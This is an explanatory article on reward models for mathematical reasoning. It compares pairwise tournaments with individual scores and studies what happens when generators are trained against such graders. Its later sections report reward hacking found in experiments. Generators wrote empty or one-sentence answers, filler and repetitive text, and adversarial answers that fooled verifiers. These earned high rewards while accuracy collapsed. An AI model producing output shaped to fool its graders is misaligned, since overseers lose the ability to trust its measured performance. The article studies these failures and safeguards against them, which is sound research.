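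It isn't clear what the scores measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as best-of-N selection by the reward model, but also as a "solved rate", the percentage of problems that have a solution meeting their criteria. The second description could mean that a problem counts as solved when any of the 16 solutions is right, in which case the reward model wouldn't have to identify the right one. The result on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, makes this reading more plausible. The 8-billion-parameter system scored 92.4%, compared with 78.0% for o1 and 39.4% for the same generator with majority voting over eight samples.

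The ablation gives some idea of how much the search contributed:

| System, with 16 rounds | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, no tree search | 78.2% | 2 of 30 |
| Tree search, generator rates its own solutions | 81.4% | 2 of 30 |
| Tree search with the pairwise reward model | 96.1% | 8 of 30 |

The tree search added little until the pairwise reward model guided it. But Zhang and colleagues never tested the reward model without the search, for example by using it to choose among 16 independent solutions, so we can't tell from their results how well it selects solutions in general.

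### Knockouts and full tournaments

A full tournament compares every pair of solutions. A knockout pairs them off, discards the losers and continues until one solution is left. For 16 solutions the costs are:

| Method | Judgments | Solutions read | Judgments if each pair is judged in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 16 | 16 | not applicable |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Full tournament | 120 | 240 | 240 |

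A knockout tournament needs about as many comparisons as individual scoring needs scores, although each comparison involves reading two solutions. Its rounds also have to run one after another. A full tournament, which compares every pair of solutions, can run all its comparisons at once, but their number grows with the square of the number of solutions. With 64 solutions, a knockout needs 63 comparisons over six rounds, and a full tournament needs 2,016.

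A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, but the best solution is eliminated if it loses a single match. If it wins each match with probability 0.9, it wins all four rounds with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) includes this calculation as a lemma but calls it an idealisation, because the relevant accuracy is the accuracy against the opponents that the best solution actually meets. In later rounds, those opponents have already won matches, so they are probably harder to beat.

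The calculation is also too pessimistic when several solutions are correct, because it doesn't matter which of them wins. Suppose each of the 16 solutions has an independent 50% chance of being correct, and a correct solution beats a wrong one with probability 0.9. The share of correct solutions among those remaining rises from 50% to 70%, 87%, 96% and 99% over the four rounds. Knockouts are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where only one or two of the solutions are correct.

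For problems with a final answer, some comparisons are unnecessary. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a knockout tournament that compares two solutions only if their final answers differ.

In a full tournament, the best solution can lose a match and still come first. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the solution with the most wins is acceptable if at least one solution is acceptable and the reward model prefers every acceptable solution to every unacceptable one. Suppose 5 of the 16 solutions are correct. Each correct solution beats all 11 wrong ones, so it has at least 11 wins. A wrong solution can beat only the other wrong ones, so it has at most 10. The winner is therefore correct no matter how the reward model judges pairs in which both solutions are correct or both are wrong.

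No reward model judges every pair correctly, and extra matches help less when the top solutions are close in quality. Suppose the better solution wins each match with probability 0.9. The best of 16 solutions then wins an average of 13.5 of its 15 matches, and the second best wins 12.7. Because this gap is less than one win, the second-best solution will often finish first. This is a serious error if only the best solution is correct, but it matters little if both are.

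### Order bias

Language models often favour a solution because of its position in the prompt. In a method like *LLaMA-Berry*'s, a reward model with this bias can answer "Yes" whichever solution comes first, so each solution beats the other. Individual scores avoid this problem because each prompt contains only one solution.

A common remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. In tests of the *Open Rubric System* (2026), a solution wins only if both verdicts favor it. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie.

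Suppose a judge recognises the better solution in 80% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 20%. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it is right 90% of the time. If it sees each pair in both orders, it gives consistent and correct verdicts for 80% of pairs and contradicts itself on the rest. The second comparison reveals which verdicts are unreliable, so a developer can use more computation on those pairs. It doesn't make the judge more accurate, because breaking the ties at random still gives 90% accuracy.

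Randomizing the order of each pair takes no extra compute. It turns position bias into noise that partly averages out over many matches, so it suits full tournaments and training better than a knockout, where one unlucky order can eliminate the best solution.

### Four tests of comparisons against individual scores

Two of the four most informative tests concern selection. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used a knockout tournament to choose among 32 solutions, and Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of tournament on proofs. The other two tests concern training. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons or rankings as rewards for reinforcement learning.

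| Test | Individual scores | Comparisons | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model*: right answers on MATH, best of 32 | 56.3% | 89.8% | base model, training data, reasoning before the verdict |
| Ma and colleagues: average mark of the chosen proof, best of 16 | 4.14 out of 7 | lower with both kinds of tournament | five gradings per proof, possibly the marking scheme |
| Zhou and colleagues: average of six benchmarks after training | 51.3 | 53.5 with a full tournament, 53.9 with a partial one | number of judgments, coarseness of the individual scores |
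| Niu and colleagues: average of seven benchmarks after training | 31.9 | 32.1 | the reward model, which ranks four solutions at once |

The largest gap comes from the least controlled comparison. A Reward Reasoning Model reads two solutions, reasons about them at length and picks the better one. It learned this through reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the better response and −1 for choosing the other. The 56.3% result is from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older reward model that gives a score without writing any reasoning.

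A second experiment suggests that much of the improvement may come from having the model reason before it gives a verdict. The researchers trained another pairwise model, DirectJudge, on the same data and from the same base models, but had it give its verdict immediately. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 90.9%, compared with 98.3% for the model that reasoned first. For the 7-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 79.5% and 90.0%. The comparison still lacks a model that reasons at length about one solution and then scores it.

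The same researchers compared a knockout with Elo ratings, which use the results of a round-robin tournament to rate each solution like a chess player. With eight solutions per MATH problem, the 32-billion-parameter model selected a correct answer 90.0% of the time with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% and 88.5%. A round-robin of eight solutions takes 28 matches, compared with 7 for a knockout, but it improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points for each model.

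*PairJudge RM* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a knockout tournament and reports significant improvements over other reward models on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. On the harder half of the problems, the relative improvement was 40% to 60%. This is encouraging because selection matters most on hard problems, but relative improvements look large when the starting score is low (a rise from 20% to 30% is a 50% improvement).

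ProofGrader's results suggest the opposite. In the same 29-problem selection test, Ma and colleagues also chose proofs with a knockout tournament and a full tournament, again using o3. Both tournaments chose better proofs than random selection, but ProofGrader did better than both at every number of candidates.

The difference in results may have more to do with the information each method received than with whether it compared proofs or scored them individually. Ma and colleagues describe the tournaments' matching rules and name the model, but they don't say whether the judge saw the reference solution and marking scheme that ProofGrader uses. If it didn't, the test is unfair to comparisons, because o3 also chose significantly worse proofs when it graded them individually without a marking scheme. A fair test would give both methods the same reference solution and marking scheme.

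Pairwise comparisons also don't always take more judgments than individual scores. With 16 proofs, a knockout takes 15 matches, while ProofGrader takes 80 gradings because it marks every proof five times. Ma and colleagues describe comparison methods as significantly more expensive, which is true of a full tournament with 120 matches. It would be useful to know how a knockout performs with five votes per match, which would take 75 judgments.

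Individual scores also beat a full tournament in Landesberg's small test on chat prompts, which is another reason to doubt that comparisons are always better. A full tournament adds more comparisons, but this doesn't make a poor judge better at comparing pairs.

### When every solution is wrong

A comparison can't show that all the solutions are wrong. The fraction problem from the beginning has the answer 14. Suppose one solution makes an algebra mistake and gets 7, while another guesses 5 without any working. A sensible judge prefers the first. This verdict has the same form as a preference for a correct solution over a lucky guess, so it doesn't show that both answers are wrong.

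Comparing more pairs doesn't show whether any of the solutions is correct. In a full tournament of 16 wrong solutions, one still finishes first, and *LLaMA-Berry* gives it a quantile score of 1. Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem either, because a tie between two wrong solutions looks the same as a tie between two correct ones.

A judge that compares two responses may have to choose one even when it finds neither satisfactory. In an example from *Reward Reasoning Model*, the model compared two programs for a task that ruled out loops and recursion. It noted in its reasoning that neither response gave the kind of solution it was looking for, then recalled that its instructions did not allow it to answer "neither", and chose the second response.

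This matters when a system has to decide whether to give an answer or whether to spend more computation on a problem. An individual score can help with both decisions if the same score means the same thing on every problem. That condition is hard to meet, as o3's generous marks for bad proofs show. A practical compromise is to select a solution by knockout tournament and then check only the winner individually. For 16 solutions, this takes 15 comparisons and one individual check.

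### Comparisons as rewards

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so adding the same constant to every score for a problem leaves the advantages unchanged. Comparisons can therefore supply rewards directly, even though they leave that constant undetermined.

*Reasoning Arena* uses pairwise comparisons when checking final answers provides no signal. If a group of eight solutions contains both right and wrong answers, the check supplies the rewards as usual. If all eight are right or all are wrong, a language model compares the solutions instead. This happened in a little under half of the groups.

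A full tournament of eight solutions takes 28 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also designed a version that needs fewer comparisons and runs while the generator is still writing. It compares each new solution with the current best, median and worst of the earlier ones. The second solution can be compared with only one other, the third with two and the remaining five with three each, for a total of 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18.

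The solutions face different opponents in this version, so counting wins would be unfair. Zhou and colleagues instead fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results and rescale them to between 0 and 1. They randomize the order within each pair to reduce order bias.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter generator and tested it on four sets of competition mathematics, one set of science questions and one of programming tasks. With only the answer check, it averaged 46.3. Adding individual scores for the unanimous groups raised the average to 51.3, while adding a full tournament for those groups raised it to 53.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging the reasoning in those groups at all, and a smaller part came from comparing solutions. Comparisons had a larger advantage when the judge's rewards replaced the answer check in every group. In that setting, a full tournament averaged 51.6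 and individual scores averaged 47.3.

This is the best controlled of the four tests because the generator, training method and choice of groups stay the same. The judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, was trained to grade proofs individually, so it should have had no special advantage at comparing them.

The gap has other possible explanations. The individual scoring was modelled on a scale with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), so eight solutions will often have tied, whereas a tournament can separate them more finely. The tournaments also used two to three and a half times as many judgments. Averaging three individual scores per solution would have made the number of judgments similar and broken some of the ties.

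The results are noisy too. The full tournament did 3.2 points better than the partial one on the 2024 AIME and 4.4 points worse on the 2026 AIME. Both gaps between these two versions of the same method are larger than the average advantage of 2.2 points over individual scores, so that advantage is suggestive at best.

Comparisons also made training more efficient. Ordinary training discards unanimous groups and samples new ones to replace them, so it needed about 908 solutions per training step. Both versions of *Reasoning Arena* needed about half as many, and each step took 27% to 41% less time, even including the time spent judging.

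When all the solutions in a group reach the right answer, the judge can rank sound arguments above lucky ones. When all of them are wrong, the rescaling still gives the best one a reward of 1, so training makes a wrong solution more likely. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge ranked structured attempts, such as working out a pattern from small cases, above unsupported guesses. These rankings may teach the generator useful habits, but the overall results don't show how much the all-wrong groups contributed.

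### Ranks instead of scores

Niu and colleagues keep only the order of the solutions. When there is no answer check, a solution's reward is

(number of ranks − its rank) / (number of ranks − 1)

so four solutions get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however far apart their original scores were. This prevents one extreme score from dominating the group. But it also gives the same rewards to four nearly identical solutions as to four very different ones, so it can turn meaningless differences into strong training signals.

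When there is an answer check, they add a small bonus for rank to its result of 0 or 1:

reward = result of the check + 0.1 × tanh(number of ranks / rank − 1)

Tanh never exceeds 1, so the bonus stays below 0.1 and a wrong solution can't get a higher reward than a correct one. Niu and colleagues intended the bonus to favour the top solutions, but the formula hardly separates them and mostly distinguishes the weaker solutions from one another. With eight ranks, the top solution gets a bonus of about 0.100, the second 0.099, the fourth 0.076 and the last 0.

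They also deal with the problem of all-wrong groups. A wrong solution's advantage can't rise above 0.001, and a correct solution's can't fall below −0.001. In an all-wrong group, training can therefore make the worst attempts less likely but barely reinforces the best one. In an all-correct group, it reinforces the best solutions and hardly penalises the others.

One reward model reads four solutions at once and predicts their order. Reading them together should give it the same advantage as a pairwise judge, with fewer calls. For a group of eight solutions, the program splits them into two sets of four, then combines the results.

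On eight mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter generator averaged 65.9% when trained with the rank bonus and 62.9% with ordinary GRPO. The reward model's rankings explain only part of this difference. The program ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, then groups the correct ones by length into 2,048-token bands and puts shorter bands first. The reward model determines the order only within a band.

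A smaller experiment tested the effect of ranking separately from the effect of reading solutions together. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either ordinary GRPO, ranks derived from another reward model's individual scores, or ranks from their own reward model, which reads solutions together. The averages were 31.3%, 31.9% and 32.1%, respectively. Adding ranks from individual scores therefore gained 0.6 points, and reading the solutions together added only another 0.2.

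Their reward model may have had little chance to do better, because much of its training data came from individual scores. That data ranked correct solutions above wrong ones, but usually ordered equally correct solutions by an existing reward model's scores. Joint reading made a much larger difference on writing tasks, where training with their reward model led to a score of 81.3 out of 100, compared with 74.7 for the better of two existing reward models with ranked scores. Mathematics may benefit less because correctness already determines much of the order.

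### Learning individual scores from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry loss trains a reward model to give individual scores by learning from comparisons. If a strong judge makes the comparisons in advance, this compute-heavy step happens only once. The reward model then scores each new solution separately, so 16 solutions take 16 judgments, with no order bias at that stage.

Individual scores can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. When the judge's verdicts contradict one another, training has to find the scores that best fit them overall. The other verdicts can then outweigh an isolated mistake, whereas in *LLaMA-Berry*'s closure the same mistake could erase the ranking.

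*Reasoning Arena* uses a Bradley–Terry fit to turn comparisons into scores, but only for the eight solutions compared. Scoring a ninth would require new comparisons. A trained reward model predicts the score from the text of the solution, so it can also score solutions that the judge has not compared.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model. The generator learns to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, and the change in a response's probability acts as an implicit individual score. *Reward Reasoning Model* used a 32-billion-parameter judge to label pairs of responses to 80,000 prompts. Training on these labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat ability, from 18.3 to 55.4. Labels from GPT-4o raised it to 51.9, and the margins of error of the two results overlap slightly.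 The experiment shows that a pairwise judge can supply useful training data, but it doesn't test mathematical reasoning in particular.

How much pairwise comparisons help depends on what information they add to the existing labels. In the AceMath experiments, the Bradley–Terry loss beat correct-or-incorrect classification by less than a point. The pairs came from final-answer labels, so they contained no information that the classifier lacked. A judge that could tell which of two failed proofs made more progress would add new information. A good test would be to have the same judge mark a set of proofs individually and also compare them in pairs, then train one reward model on the marks and another on the comparisons.

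A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons may not get the full benefit of comparing. When two solutions differ in only one line, a judge that sees both can tell where to look for an error. A reward model that reads one solution has to find the error without that help, even if it was trained on the judge's verdicts. The developer also has to add some labels marking whether solutions are correct to make the model's scores comparable across problems, so comparisons can reduce the need for such labels but not remove it.

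## What happens when a model is trained against the reward model?

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of labelled solutions. A good result on this test can be misleading because correct solutions become rarer as problems get harder, and because the generator changes during training in response to the reward model's scores.

### When correct solutions are rare

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it is right 94% of the time. The table shows what it accepts when a generator makes 100,000 attempts at problems of increasing difficulty.

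| Attempts that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 96% |

The grader has the same error rates in every row. In the last row there are 999 wrong solutions for every correct one, so a grader that accepts even 2% of wrong solutions lets through far more wrong solutions than correct ones. To bring the share of wrong solutions among those accepted down to 17%, the grader would have to accept only about 0.018% of wrong solutions. To be 95% confident that a grader is this reliable, a developer would have to test it on about 16,600 wrong solutions and see it accept none. By comparison, the Open Proof Corpus has 5,062 proofs in total, including the correct ones.

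Because of these errors, training on very hard problems mostly reinforces wrong solutions. If the model generates 16 solutions per problem and each has a 0.1% chance of being correct, the grader accepts a wrong solution in about 28% of groups and a correct one in only 1.4%. When the grader accepts just one solution in a group, GRPO gives that solution an advantage of about +3.9. The results on Hard2Verify suggest that real reward models also make more errors on harder problems, which would lead training to reinforce even more wrong solutions.

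### How training finds the gaps

The 2% error rate is an average over many kinds of mistake. Suppose the grader always misses one kind and catches all the others. At the start, 0.1% of solutions are correct, 2% contain the mistake the grader misses, and 97.9% contain other mistakes. For simplicity, suppose the grader accepts every correct solution, and each round of training doubles the odds of an accepted solution relative to a rejected one.

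After ten rounds, 91% of solutions contain the missed mistake and fewer than 5% are correct. The average reward has risen from about 2% to 96%. The grader now accepts 95% of wrong solutions, although the grader itself has not changed. Reward hacking can arise this way without any intention to deceive, because training makes high-scoring solutions more common, whatever the reason for the high score.

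Training also leads the generator to write solutions unlike any in the reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so even a small change in wording usually gives the reward model an input it has never seen. They think this helps explain why rewording alone can change a score a lot.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. One of the two reward models they used was Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, which had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. Within 100 training steps, the reward from this model reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.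 The reward model did not penalise this sentence because it contains no mathematical error.

The generator trained against the other reward model, from Skywork, learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the higher reward came from style. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on the wording. The rest may not reflect better mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%.

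This was a severe test, because such a small generator rarely solves AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. But *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a stronger generator and a grader that could see a reference solution. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, gave each solution 0, 0.5 or 1. For the first 300 steps the 7-billion-parameter generator improved normally, reaching 44.0% on OlympiadBench. Its solutions then grew much longer and earned higher marks while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. By then the generator was producing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

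| Reward used in training | Reward model's score | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork process reward model (Tiwari and colleagues) | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | never above about 4% |
| Qwen process reward model (Tiwari and colleagues) | rose to 1.0 | fell to 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B as grader (Tan and colleagues) | rose to 1.0 | rose to 44.0%, then fell to 2.4% |

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe three forms of reward hacking by generators trained on step scores:

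- The generator discusses how to approach the problem but never solves it.
- It puts the entire solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring each step.
- It writes something irrelevant, such as "Thank you", or nothing at all.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the last form occurs because these reward models score each step without access to later steps, and so can't detect that no solution follows.

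Gadetsky and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a generator against their reward models. The generator learned to write empty or nonsensical responses when the reward model had been trained on human labels. Reward hacking began substantially later with the reward model trained without labels. In a further experiment, the trivial responses disappeared, but the generator wrote the whole solution as a single step instead.

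### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek released that January, gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated training. A reader's notes on the paper, *DeepSeek R1 Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, list two further objections to process reward models: steps are hard to define and hard to label.

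For mathematics, DeepSeek used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the correct format. Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of its first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. For general qualities such as helpfulness, DeepSeek used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

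*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, concludes that progress depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. That is good advice for problems with known answers, but it doesn't help with prose proofs, which lack a reliable verifier. For DeepSeekMath-V2, later in 2025, DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs.

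If the generator writes formal proofs, developers can reward individual steps without a learned reward model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that splits a Lean proof into tactics, the commands that carry out its steps. Lean reports which tactic fails, and the training program combines this with the result for the whole proof. The generator can't raise its reward with persuasive wording, but the method works only for problems that someone has stated in Lean.

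### Using the lowest step score

Cheng and colleagues traced much of the reward hacking they saw to adding up step scores. Suppose a solution has three good steps that each score 0.9 and a wrong one that scores 0.1, for a sum of 2.8. If the generator adds ten harmless remarks that also score 0.9, the sum rises to 11.8, but the solution is no better and its lowest score is still 0.1.

They therefore made the reward depend on the lowest score. The training program multiplies each step score rᵢ by a weight and adds up the results:

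weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), with T = 0.1

If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the total is about 0.1. The low score counts against the worst step and the steps before it, but barely affects later steps.

Cheng and colleagues trained several generators on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a reward model that was trained on PRM800K's human labels and scored 57.5 on ProcessBench. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even when they also checked some final answers. By training step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics generator's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. When they used the lowest step score instead, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on MATH as training with a final-answer check in about 30% as many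 steps.

But the generator still began to hack the reward at training step 270, and reward hacking occurred in every run that relied on step scores alone. Scoring a solution by its worst step doesn't guard against empty solutions, because a solution with no claims has no bad step. The Qwen reward model in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment also used the lowest step score, and the generator exploited it within 100 training steps.

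Using the lowest step score as the reward doesn't directly require more labels, but it makes label quality more important. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps. If these errors are independent, 45% of correct 30-step solutions will get a low reward because of at least one such error. Developers also need an independent measure of correctness to know when to stop training. Cheng and colleagues detected the hacking because they were also tracking final answers, and they reported results from the best saved version of each generator. For proofs, people would have to grade new solutions throughout training to detect hacking in the same way.

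### Adding a final-answer check

Cheng and colleagues had more success when they used step scores for all the problems and added a final-answer check for a tenth of them, about 800. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics generator. The last column leaves out the 2023 AMC, a test with only 40 problems.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without the AMC |
|---|---|---|
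| No training | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Final-answer check on all problems | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, with a final-answer check on a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Almost all of the combination's apparent advantage comes from the AMC, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60.0%. The reported average for step scores alone seems wrong, since the five listed scores average 48.3. The results for the other two generators better support combining the rewards, because the combination beat the better of the two separate rewards by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

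Tan and colleagues combined the rewards differently. Multiplying the grader's mark by the result of the answer check prevented the collapse, because wrong answers then earned nothing. But accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.7%, only slightly above the 46.3% reached with the answer check alone. Their preferred method adds two advantages. One compares right and wrong answers across the whole group, and the other compares the grader's marks among the right answers only.

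Suppose two of four solutions are right and two are wrong, and the grader gives the right ones marks of 1 and 0.5. The answer check gives each right solution +1 and each wrong one −1. The grader then adds 1 to the better of the right solutions and subtracts 1 from the other, so the totals are +2, 0, −1 and −1. A wrong solution can't raise its total by getting a high mark from the grader.

This method reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench and improved the average across mathematics benchmarks for all five generators tested. These results measure only final answers, so they don't show how much the reasoning improved. If the grader mistakenly deducts points from one correct solution, training could discourage that solution more strongly than a wrong one. For example, if eight of 16 solutions are right and the grader gives seven of them 1 and the eighth 0.5, the eighth ends up with −1.65, while a wrong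 answer gets −1.

Both methods need known answers, and Tan and colleagues' grader also needs a reference solution for each of its 20,000 problems. This is manageable for ordinary problems, because one known answer can check any number of new solutions, but each new proof has to be read. At 20 minutes each, marking a tenth of the 512 solutions in one of Cheng and colleagues' training steps would take about 17 hours.

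### Updating the reward model

Another safeguard is to retrain the reward model on the generator's latest mistakes. In the ten-round example above, a random sample of 1,000 solutions would contain about 20 cases of the mistake the reward model missed before training, and more than 900 afterwards. Reward hacking makes a reward model's weaknesses easier to find, but someone still has to recognise the solutions as wrong. Once the reward model learns to reject them, training can move the generator towards another mistake, which needs new labels.

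DeepSeekMath-V2 kept labelling new proofs as its generator improved, and it is the strongest evidence that this approach can work for proofs. Its earlier rounds still relied on experts, so the method reduced the need for human labels but did not remove it.

When known answers are available, a final-answer check can supply the labels for updating the reward model. PRIME updates an implicit process reward model this way while the generator trains. Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still rely heavily on known answers. In their comparison, a generator trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 on the same five benchmarks, close to the 48.3 for one trained with an answer check alone, although the two training setups differed in other ways.

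Updating the reward model also creates a new risk. In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn that generators and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. If the same language models label the new data and grade the results, developers may not notice the problem. They therefore need some labels from outside the training loop, and fresh ones as the generator changes.

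A generator can still learn to exploit a grader that agreed closely with human marks before training. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs, with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. Its developers compared graders, instructions and reasoning budgets, looking for close agreement with human marks and fast responses. This is a sensible way to choose a grader, but GPT-OSS-20B is also the model that Tan and colleagues' generator learned to exploit. Tiwari and colleagues recommend also testing a reward model before use by training a generator against it and checking whether rewards and true accuracy rise together. This test also requires problems with known answers or people to mark the solutions.

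### Exploiting the answer check

Final-answer checks can also fail when a model is trained against them. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that generators learn to exploit checks that use a language model, which inflates their rewards. Checkers that reason before giving a verdict were especially vulnerable to adversarial answers. Replacing a rule with a language model to accept more correct answers can therefore bring back the exploitation that the answer check was supposed to prevent.

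An answer check can reward bad solutions, even though most developers would consider it safe. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined an answer check with doubled step scores, the check began to accept long and highly repetitive solutions at step 361. Training collapsed four steps later. The researchers tried giving such solutions no reward, but the generator learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure didn't detect. The step scores also influenced this run, so it doesn't show that an answer check alone would have caused the collapse.

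When Tan and colleagues used only an answer check, accuracy declined more slowly. On OlympiadBench, it peaked at 46.3% and fell to 43.0% by the end of training. They attribute the decline to a lack of signal, since the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. The 3.3-point drop is small compared with the drop of more than 40 points when the grader's marks were the only reward.

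An answer check is harder to exploit because polished wording alone can't produce a matching answer. The generator can still be rewarded for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, and preventing that requires judging the reasoning itself.
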